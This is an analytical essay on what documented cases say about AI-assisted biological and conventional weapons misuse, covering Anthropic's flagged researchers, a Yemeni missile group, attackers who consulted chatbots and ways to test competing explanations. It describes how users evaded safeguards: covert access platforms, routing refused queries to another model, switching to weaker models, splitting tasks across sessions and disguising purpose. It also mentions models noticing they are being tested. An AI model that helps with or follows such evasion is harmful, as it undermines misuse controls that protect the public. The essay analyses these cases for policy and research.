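| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing | Limited the researcher to weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | A complete grant application in about an hour | None |
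| Cataloguing and optimising venom molecules, mainly for medicines | Building the catalogue and the software | Very little |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computational work and progress reports | Very little |

The chikungunya case shows how hard it is to keep a determined user out. Anthropic's classifier blocked the grant application in May 2026. The company investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform hid its users' locations and used a type of account for which Anthropic keeps no record of conversations. Its developer also built a system that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse.

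Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus as loss of function rather than gain of function.

In the bird flu case, safeguards had a clearer effect. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, exchanging thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that most of the help was clerical. The research group probably already had samples of the virus, so the difficulty of getting materials, which stops most novices, would not have stopped these scientists.

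Claude gave much more help in the other three cases, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. The orthopoxvirus application proposed removing a gene to weaken the virus. Knowing what the gene does could equally help someone strengthen a virus, but the request looked beneficial. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the proteins' identities vague in progress reports. This could be a sign of weapons work or of a scientist protecting unpublished results.

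### Legitimate research and missed cases

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. McPhillips described all of them as potentially concerning in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. But according to Anthropic's report, most were "ordinary civilian science" and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the same work could serve both medicine and weapons. If "most" means more than half, at least 18 were ordinary and at most 17 had that potential.

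Anthropic could not tell whether the five cases were legitimate. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that users don't announce that they want a weapon to kill everybody. The scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

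If weapons projects are rare, most flagged projects will probably be legitimate. Suppose 10,000 legitimate virology projects and one weapons project use a model, and monitoring flags the weapons project and 1% of the legitimate ones. Investigators would examine 101 projects, 100 of them legitimate. Banning all 101 users would stop the weapons project, at least on that model, but the number of bans would be a very poor measure of how many people want biological weapons.

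The number of cases Anthropic missed is harder to estimate. The company can't read conversations it doesn't keep, and users can divide a suspicious project into harmless-looking pieces. In a separate case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware, but the safeguards were less reliable when the user spread the work over several smaller sessions.

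The 30-day search also covered only activity linked to state institutions. It would have missed a lone American with an ordinary account, who is closer to the person most warnings about AI misuse describe. Finding no such person in that search is therefore not evidence that none exists.

Anthropic could estimate how many dangerous users it misses by having testers imitate them without telling its investigators. If the investigators found 20 of 100 test accounts, the five known cases would suggest about 25 in total. Real offenders might be better or worse at hiding than the testers, but even a rough detection rate would make the published cases much more informative.

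### The missile cell in Yemen

The intent is much clearer in one of the report's conventional weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for three programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. McPhillips writes that the description appears to fit the Iran-backed Houthi rebels.

The group used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research, and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work between sessions.

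The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

This case shows that people with hostile aims and access to hardware do seek AI's help, and that safeguards don't always prevent them from getting it. Either a hardware problem or bad software could have caused the test to fail, so we can't tell from it whether the main obstacle was physical. Because the group wanted missiles, a familiar weapon in Yemen's war, its case is weak evidence about whether anyone wants a new way to kill civilians in large numbers.

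### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Police and prosecutors have described chatbot use in several attacks, which makes it possible to compare what people asked with what they did.

| Attack | What the attacker asked about | Weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives, ammunition and fireworks law | Fireworks and fuel in a truck | Attacker dead, seven people with minor injuries |
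| Palm Springs, May 2025 | How to make powerful explosives | Car bomb | Attacker dead, four bystanders in hospital, clinic destroyed |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | OpenAI saw signs of possible violence | Guns | Eight victims and the attacker dead |

Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself just before the explosion. The sheriff said there was "clear evidence" that ChatGPT had helped Livelsberger plan the attack, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025).

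ChatGPT's help apparently didn't produce an effective bomb. OPB's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion* (2025) describes a crude device and says that the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the blast. Investigators suspected that the soldier had planned more damage. But Fortune (2025) reported that he left notes calling the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call", so he may not have wanted to kill many people. He also had years of military training, which makes it hard to know what ChatGPT added.

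Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The U.S. Department of Justice says he believed that non-existence is best and that nobody should be born without their consent. Prosecutors quoted by the Long Beach Post say he used an AI chat application to research explosives three days before Daniel Park came to stay with him. The two then allegedly ran experiments in Bartkus's garage over about two weeks.

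Prosecutors also accused Park of sending Bartkus about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient and paying for another 90, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Officials said the bomb scene was possibly the largest ever in Southern California, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025). The public account shows that Bartkus asked a chatbot about explosives, but not whether its answers were right or whether he used them. A partner, a large supply of materials and time to practise probably mattered more than the chatbot's answers.

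Bartkus's beliefs gave him more reason than most attackers have to want people in general to die, yet he chose to bomb a single building. Either he didn't want a mass killing, or he wanted one but thought he couldn't carry it out. Investigators might be able to tell which from his full conversations with the AI, since someone who had considered using a pathogen would probably have asked about it.

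Boko Haram militants also asked for help with familiar methods. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that they reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping. After a lot of practice, they used the motorcycles in a successful attack. Pearl thinks a good motocross book would probably have helped them too.

Closing someone's chatbot account doesn't stop them from using a gun. When OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, it considered telling the police but decided not to because it saw no credible plan, according to iwirednews' *OpenAI says it will change ChatGPT safety protocols* (2026).

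More cases like these will probably come to light even if attackers don't use chatbots any more often. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and 146 in the following six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. These requests cover all kinds of crime, but they suggest that the police now check chatbot records more often, which would partly explain a rise in the number of attackers known to have used AI.

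### Questions about poisons

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented prosecution of someone who used a chatbot to make a toxin for a mass attack. The closest evidence is a Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Pearl, which reported that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities.

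Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the conversations and reportedly found some of the answers "deadly accurate". ChatGPT had explained the steps at a level a high school student could follow.

Some of these people were probably curious, writing fiction, or testing the chatbot. Others may have wanted to poison one person rather than carry out a mass-casualty attack. Even so, people clearly do ask chatbots for this kind of help.

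The case also weakens the idea that refusals alone have prevented attacks. ChatGPT gave at least some of these people accurate answers, yet no public attack seems to have followed. They may have lacked serious intent, found the practical work too hard, or been frightened off by the ban. Someone may also have used the information to poison a person, and a doctor may have mistaken the poisoning for an illness.

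Following up on these few hundred people would help more than counting further bans. If the police found that almost none of them had bought materials or tried anything, low demand would look like the best explanation. If dozens had tried and failed, the bottleneck explanation would look much stronger. OpenAI has at least begun to tell the police more. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), though it gave no earlier figure for comparison.

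### Biological attacks before AI

Biological attacks were rare long before chatbots had safeguards. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen. Even if all of them had happened in the past 50 years, that would be about one every two years. At that rate, the chance of a year and a half without an attack is about 49%, so a gap that long needs no special explanation. Most past attacks killed few people or none, so attacks that kill many are rarer still.

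The best-known cases suggest that both motive and skill were obstacles. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon with a fairly sophisticated laboratory, made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars in ten restaurants with salmonella. Nobody died, but the cult was trying to keep people from voting in a local election, not to kill them.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, equipment and bacteria that most people lack. Yet the attacker sent the anthrax by post, and some of the letters told the recipients to take penicillin, which someone trying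 to kill as many people as possible is unlikely to have done.

Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest evidence of practical obstacles. The cult wanted mass deaths and had hundreds of millions of dollars, university-trained scientists and several years to work. It tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, but is not known to have killed anyone with either.

In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but apparently nobody fell seriously ill. Scientists later found that the bacteria matched a strain used in animal vaccines, which is normally harmless. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In the 1995 subway attack, members punctured plastic bags of sarin and let it leak onto the train floors. Besides the 14 deaths, the attack caused 50 severe injuries, according to Transformer.

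A good chatbot might have prevented some of these mistakes. Choosing the wrong bacteria seems to have been a failure of knowledge, the area where models have improved fastest. Growing, preparing and spreading the right bacteria would still have taken practical skill. Aum's record is therefore good evidence that money and scientific training were not enough before AI, but much weaker evidence that they would not be enough now.

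Aum's anthrax attack also shows that a failed attempt can go unnoticed. The authorities learned what the cult had sprayed only after the subway attack, about two years later. If a small group using a chatbot has failed in the same way, we might not know yet.

### What the cases imply for the four explanations

Aum Shinrikyo seriously wanted to cause mass deaths, so the extreme version of the low-demand explanation, that nobody does, is false. The recent cases are weaker evidence against it, because the Yemen group wanted weapons for a war, Anthropic does not claim that the five scientists intended harm, and we don't know how many of the ChatGPT users were serious. A moderate version, in which people who want to cause mass deaths exist but are very rare, fits all of these cases.

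Aum's failures with biology may also have discouraged later attackers from trying. If so, the bottleneck would have caused that low demand, and demand could rise if AI made the work look easier.

Low demand and a bottleneck could each explain why some attackers consulted chatbots and then used bombs or guns, but the conversations would differ. With a bottleneck, we would expect some attackers to ask about pathogens or toxins, become discouraged and settle for something simpler, whereas with low demand we would expect them to ask about bombs and guns from the start. The published descriptions of the Las Vegas and Palm Springs conversations mention only conventional weapons, which slightly favours low demand.

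Tech Against Terrorism's thirty-odd cases would allow a better test. If investigators read the full conversations in 30 cases and found no questions about pathogens or toxins, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such attackers ask about them. The sample would not include people who considered these weapons and then gave up on violence altogether, so interest among everyone who considers violence could be higher.

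The bans and blocks are good evidence that safeguards have some effect. The bird flu researcher used weaker models because the stronger ones refused to help, and the operator of the chikungunya platform would not have built a way around refusals unless they were an obstacle. But the research continued in both cases. None of the public cases involves a person who intended an attack, could have carried it out with AI's help, and gave up after losing access.

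The not-yet explanation depends on whom AI helps and when. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer be sure this is true of its current ones. If that is right, the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attackers could not have got expert-level help with biology even if they had asked. We can therefore infer little from their choices in 2025 about what similar people will do with the models of 2026.

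Experts disagree about whom to watch. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, who thought the main threat was AI lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist. Anthropic's five cases and the anthrax letters involve trained scientists, which gives the second view some support. But Anthropic searched hardest among state institutions, where nearly everyone doing biology has training.

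AI companies could settle some of this with records they already have. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The most useful data would be how many people asked about mass-casualty weapons, how many got an answer, and what the police found when they followed up on referrals.

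## Which explanations cannot yet be tested

AI companies already hold records that could settle some disputes about misuse, but other disputes would continue even if the companies published everything. A claim can be hard to test for three reasons, each with its own remedy.

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No observation could contradict the claim | "AI will enable a catastrophe eventually" | A more precise claim, with a date and a threshold |
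| The data are secret, or nobody has collected them | "Most would-be attackers give up when a chatbot refuses" | Disclosure, or new studies |
| The events are too rare to give an answer in time | "AI has raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%" | Counting something more common, such as failed attempts |

### Claims that fit any outcome

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Einstein's theory of gravity impressed him because it predicted how far starlight would shift near the sun during the 1919 eclipse, and a different shift would have counted against it. He contrasted it with Freud's psychoanalysis. A Freudian can say that a man who tries to drown a child is driven by a repressed desire, and that another man who jumps into the water to save the child has channelled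 the same desire into something good. Neither man's behaviour tests the theory, because a Freudian could have explained the opposite just as easily.

The claim that AI will eventually enable a catastrophe can't be proven wrong unless it includes a deadline. An attack could prove it right, but a year without one doesn't rule out an attack later. Popper similarly pointed out that nobody can conclusively refute the statement that unicorns exist, because failing to find one in one place doesn't mean there are none elsewhere.

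Popper thought untestable claims could still be meaningful, and that some could become testable later. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the sun initially made no predictions that could have refuted it, but astronomers later found ways to test it. Similarly, biologists could argue for years about whether beginners can learn laboratory techniques without a mentor, but the question became much easier to answer once Active Site put 153 beginners in a laboratory.

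### Blaming a side assumption

Even a precise prediction can fail without refuting the idea behind it. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories. When the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended this argument to all knowledge.

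The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the point with two planets. In the 19th century, Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, they likewise proposed a planet called Vulcan close to the sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and nobody explained Mercury's orbit properly until Einstein did.

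Popper accepted a rescue of this kind if it led to new predictions that could turn out false. Both planets met that standard, since astronomers could look for them. He objected to excuses that made no new predictions. When capitalism did not collapse as Marxists had expected, some of them blamed counter-revolutionaries without saying which of their actions had saved it or what would happen next.

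People who expected AI to help novices in the 2025 laboratory trial can also say that their prediction failed because one of several side assumptions was wrong. If the problem was bad advice from the models, novices who follow the better advice of 2026 models should succeed more often. If the problem was poor use of the chatbots, a new group given much more training with the same mid-2025 models should do better than the original group. The organiser who wrote METR's post adds that outside developers may need months to build good tools around a model, so a trial could be run too early to show everything the model can do.

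Real attackers might be more determined than the participants, but this explanation predicts nothing until someone estimates how much determination matters. Researchers could test this by offering some participants a large bonus for finishing and seeing whether they succeed more often than the rest.

Tests of the models themselves have a similar weakness. Transformer reports that models seem increasingly aware of when someone is testing them, so a low score may understate what a model can do. A person who fears AI could use this to dismiss every reassuring result. They could make the objection testable by predicting that scores will rise when testers disguise the test.

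### A weak and a testable form of each explanation

The thresholds in the last column are only examples, and someone who holds an explanation might reasonably choose others.

| Explanation | Weak form | How people rescue it | Testable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Some physical step will always stop attackers | Point to another step whenever AI overcomes one | Even with 2028 models, fewer than 10% of novices will complete the core tasks of the 2025 trial |
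| Safeguard | Safeguards have prevented attacks | Count every quiet year as a success | On a harmless task that filters treat as dangerous, novices will succeed at least twice as often with safeguards off |
| Low demand | Nobody really wants to do this | Call each attacker an exception | Fewer than five people or groups a year will make a serious attempt to build a pandemic virus |
| Not yet | Catastrophe will come once models are good enough | Move the date | Within three years of a trial in which 25% of novices with AI finish the core tasks, investigators will document ten serious AI-assisted attempts |

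Forecasters have already made dated, numerical predictions about part of the "not yet" explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them, after they had learned the result of the 2025 trial, to predict the results of repeats with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030, up from 5% in 2025.

If four of 77 AI users finished again in 2030, that would be fairly good evidence against the forecast. That exact result would have about a 20% chance if the true success rate were still 5% and a 4% chance if it had risen to 11%, so it would be about five times as likely if the rate had not changed. Smaller changes are hard to detect, and researchers would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 7% success rate from an 11% one.

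A stronger version of the not-yet explanation is easier to disprove. Anyone who thinks 2026 models can guide an ordinary science graduate through the whole process should predict far more than 7%, and a trial of the original size could show that prediction to be wrong.

Safeguards may have prevented attacks, but the most direct test of this explanation would be unethical. A company would have to stop refusing weapons requests from randomly chosen users and see how many more attacks followed.

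The record of attacks is a poor way to tell whether protections have worked or AI never helped anybody. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only to 0.4% if strong protections were also in place. On these estimates, epidemics would be almost as rare with AI help and working protections as with no AI help. We would need about 1,600 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 0.4% by 5 to 1.

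The protections in that scenario included keeping frontier model weights private and legally requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Today people can download capable open-weight models, and American law still doesn't require screening, so the survey is not evidence that today's safeguards would bring the risk down to 0.4%.

The low-demand explanation, that few people want to cause a catastrophe, cannot yet be tested because its supporters can treat any attacker as an exception. They can call Aum Shinrikyo a uniquely strange cult, then find something unique about the next attacker too. They could prevent this by saying in advance how many exceptions they expect.

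GovAI assumes that, among people able to make an epidemic virus, the number who would try in a given year is about 30 in 100 million for those with laboratory biology doctorates, 3 in 100 million for science and engineering graduates, and 1 in 100 million for everyone else. If these rates also applied to people without the ability, the three groups would produce about 2.6 attempts a year. GovAI thinks AI coaching could double the rates in the two less skilled groups, which would raise the total to about 5.2.

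Five years of records should then contain 13 attempts without AI coaching or 26 with it. Investigators could tell the difference if they found most of the attempts. If they found only one in ten, the expected totals would be 1.3 and 2.6, which are too close to distinguish.

**Bottleneck.** Sceptics who once said that chatbots were no more useful than a search engine can now say that the bottleneck is troubleshooting in the laboratory. If AI removes that bottleneck too, they can say that it is obtaining materials or releasing the pathogen.

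An attack has several difficult steps, so a supporter of this explanation can have a good reason to change which one they say prevents attacks. But they should rank the steps beforehand and say how much the risk would rise if AI removed one. GovAI rates identifying a suitable virus and doing the laboratory work as hard, and obtaining materials as only moderately difficult. On that ranking, someone who stops citing laboratory work as the barrier and cites materials instead is relying on a weaker barrier, and should raise their estimate of the risk. The ranking could change, because GovAI describes the evidence for both "hard" ratings as limited.

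### Different explanations, same record

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a shopping example to show how several theories can fit the same evidence. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, they can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

Each row below is an equally simple account of how a century might produce one successful attack. The numbers are invented.

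| Main obstacle | People who seriously want to attack | Give up after a refusal | Fail in the laboratory | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and laboratory work | 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 1 |
| Laboratory work | 100 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Low demand | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The number of successful attacks can't distinguish these accounts. If the police found every failed attempt, they could recognise the low-demand case but still couldn't tell the other two apart. Only an AI company could see the 900 people who gave up after a refusal, and even the company might not know that they were serious, because a would-be killer who gives up can look the same in its logs as a curious teenager who asks one alarming question and leaves.

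The not-yet explanation could be true alongside any of the three accounts, because it concerns whether better models will reduce the number of laboratory failures. Researchers need results from several generations of models to distinguish it from the bottleneck explanation; a more detailed count of today's failures would not be enough.

GovAI says the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. The low demand in the last row could therefore result from the bottleneck.

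Some people accept all four explanations: that few people want to cause mass deaths, that refusals discourage many of those who do, that the rest fail in the laboratory, and that better models will soon change this. They may well be right, but a quiet decade, a series of failed plots and a successful attack would all fit their view. No one else can test it unless they estimate how many would-be attackers each obstacle stops.

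Most disputes about AI misuse seem to be ones that evidence could settle, since somebody could in principle record what attackers tried and why they stopped. But some of that evidence will never exist, because private copies of open-weight models and some business accounts leave no conversations for a provider to check.

### Acting before there is proof

An explanation that is hard to test may still be true, and people can die while we wait for proof. GovAI estimates that the AI abilities it considers would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, causing about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Someone who relied only on the record of epidemics would need about 190 years without one to favour the lower figure by 5 to 1. If the higher figure were right, the additional expected deaths over that time would be about 2.3 million.

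This is a good reason to prepare for rare disasters on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't justify every precaution, because anybody can describe a disaster large enough to make a tiny probability look important. The estimates still need supporting reasons, and precautions can do harm, such as when refusals hold up medical research.

The METR author wants companies to build safeguards before the need for them is proven, but thinks the decision to switch them on can depend on the evidence. He thinks a company that hosts its model can sometimes accept a few months of higher risk, provided misuse is unlikely, because it can still tighten the safeguards if a trial gives a bad result. A developer can't do this after publishing a model's weights, so it should require stronger evidence of safety before release.

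### What exists in 2026

| What would help | What exists | Who runs it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts with thresholds | Forecasts of trial results and of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 | Forecasting Research Institute | Few predict the number of attempts |
| Trials for each generation of models | One large laboratory trial, with mid-2025 models | Active Site | No published repeat |
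| Counts of refused and escalated requests | Selected cases and some totals for police referrals | Anthropic and OpenAI | No regular totals by type of weapon |
| Incident reporting | State laws | California, New York and Illinois | California's law leaves out most failed attempts |
| Independent access to data | Government tests of models | AISI and CAISI | No regular public findings from users' requests or intelligence files |

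Virology experts and superforecasters predicted the 2025 trial's result for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expected 40% of the AI group to finish, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5%. The superforecasters were closer, but both groups of forecasters were small, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more here than knowledge of virology.

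Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. An unchanged estimate makes sense for someone who thinks laboratory skill is not the main obstacle, but it could also come from explaining away an unwelcome result. Having people write down the reasons for their estimates before the trial would help distinguish the two.

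The outbreak forecast is almost impossible to check. After the trial, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.2%, and they said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that AI made novices five times as successful. A 2028 without an outbreak would be 99.8% likely at the lower estimate and 99.3% likely at the higher one.

Forecasts of attacks also need to define precisely what counts as an attack. GovAI cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, so whether the predicted attack happened depends partly on whether those bombs count. Even if no attack had happened, that would be only weak evidence against a 50% forecast.

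Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish regular figures for how many users asked about mass-casualty weapons, how many it refused, and how many tried again. Anthropic's September report is unusually detailed, but Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, so they can't show how common each kind of misuse is. OpenAI gives a total for police referrals without saying how many concerned mass-casualty weapons.

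**Incident reporting.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report will contain anonymised and aggregated information, and the Act exempts the companies' own incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the text of the Act on Counsel Stack.

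California's AI safety law, as passed in 2025, defines reportable incidents mostly by actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. A company that refuses a would-be attacker and closes the account will therefore usually have nothing to report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that even a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law. The first annual report could list very few incidents even if many people attempted misuse.

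New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. In November, California announced further steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could still improve the data, and the most useful change for the questions here would be to include serious failed attempts, separate them from accidents, and record the step at which each one failed.

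Governments and companies each hold information that the other lacks. Anthropic says AI providers can see threats in real-world use that even governments can't. But according to Transformer, it has also said that restrictions on information limit its understanding of who might carry out an attack and what they can do. Security agencies keep some of that information secret because publishing it could help an attacker.

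Independent researchers with security clearance could compare the two sets of records and publish only totals, such as how many people banned for serious weapons requests later bought relevant materials or contacted a known extremist group. This would intrude on users' privacy, so it would need strict limits on whose records the researchers could open. It would also miss customers whose conversations nobody stores. Anthropic now argues that providers need to retain some data and verify users' institutions before offering them the most advanced biological capabilities.
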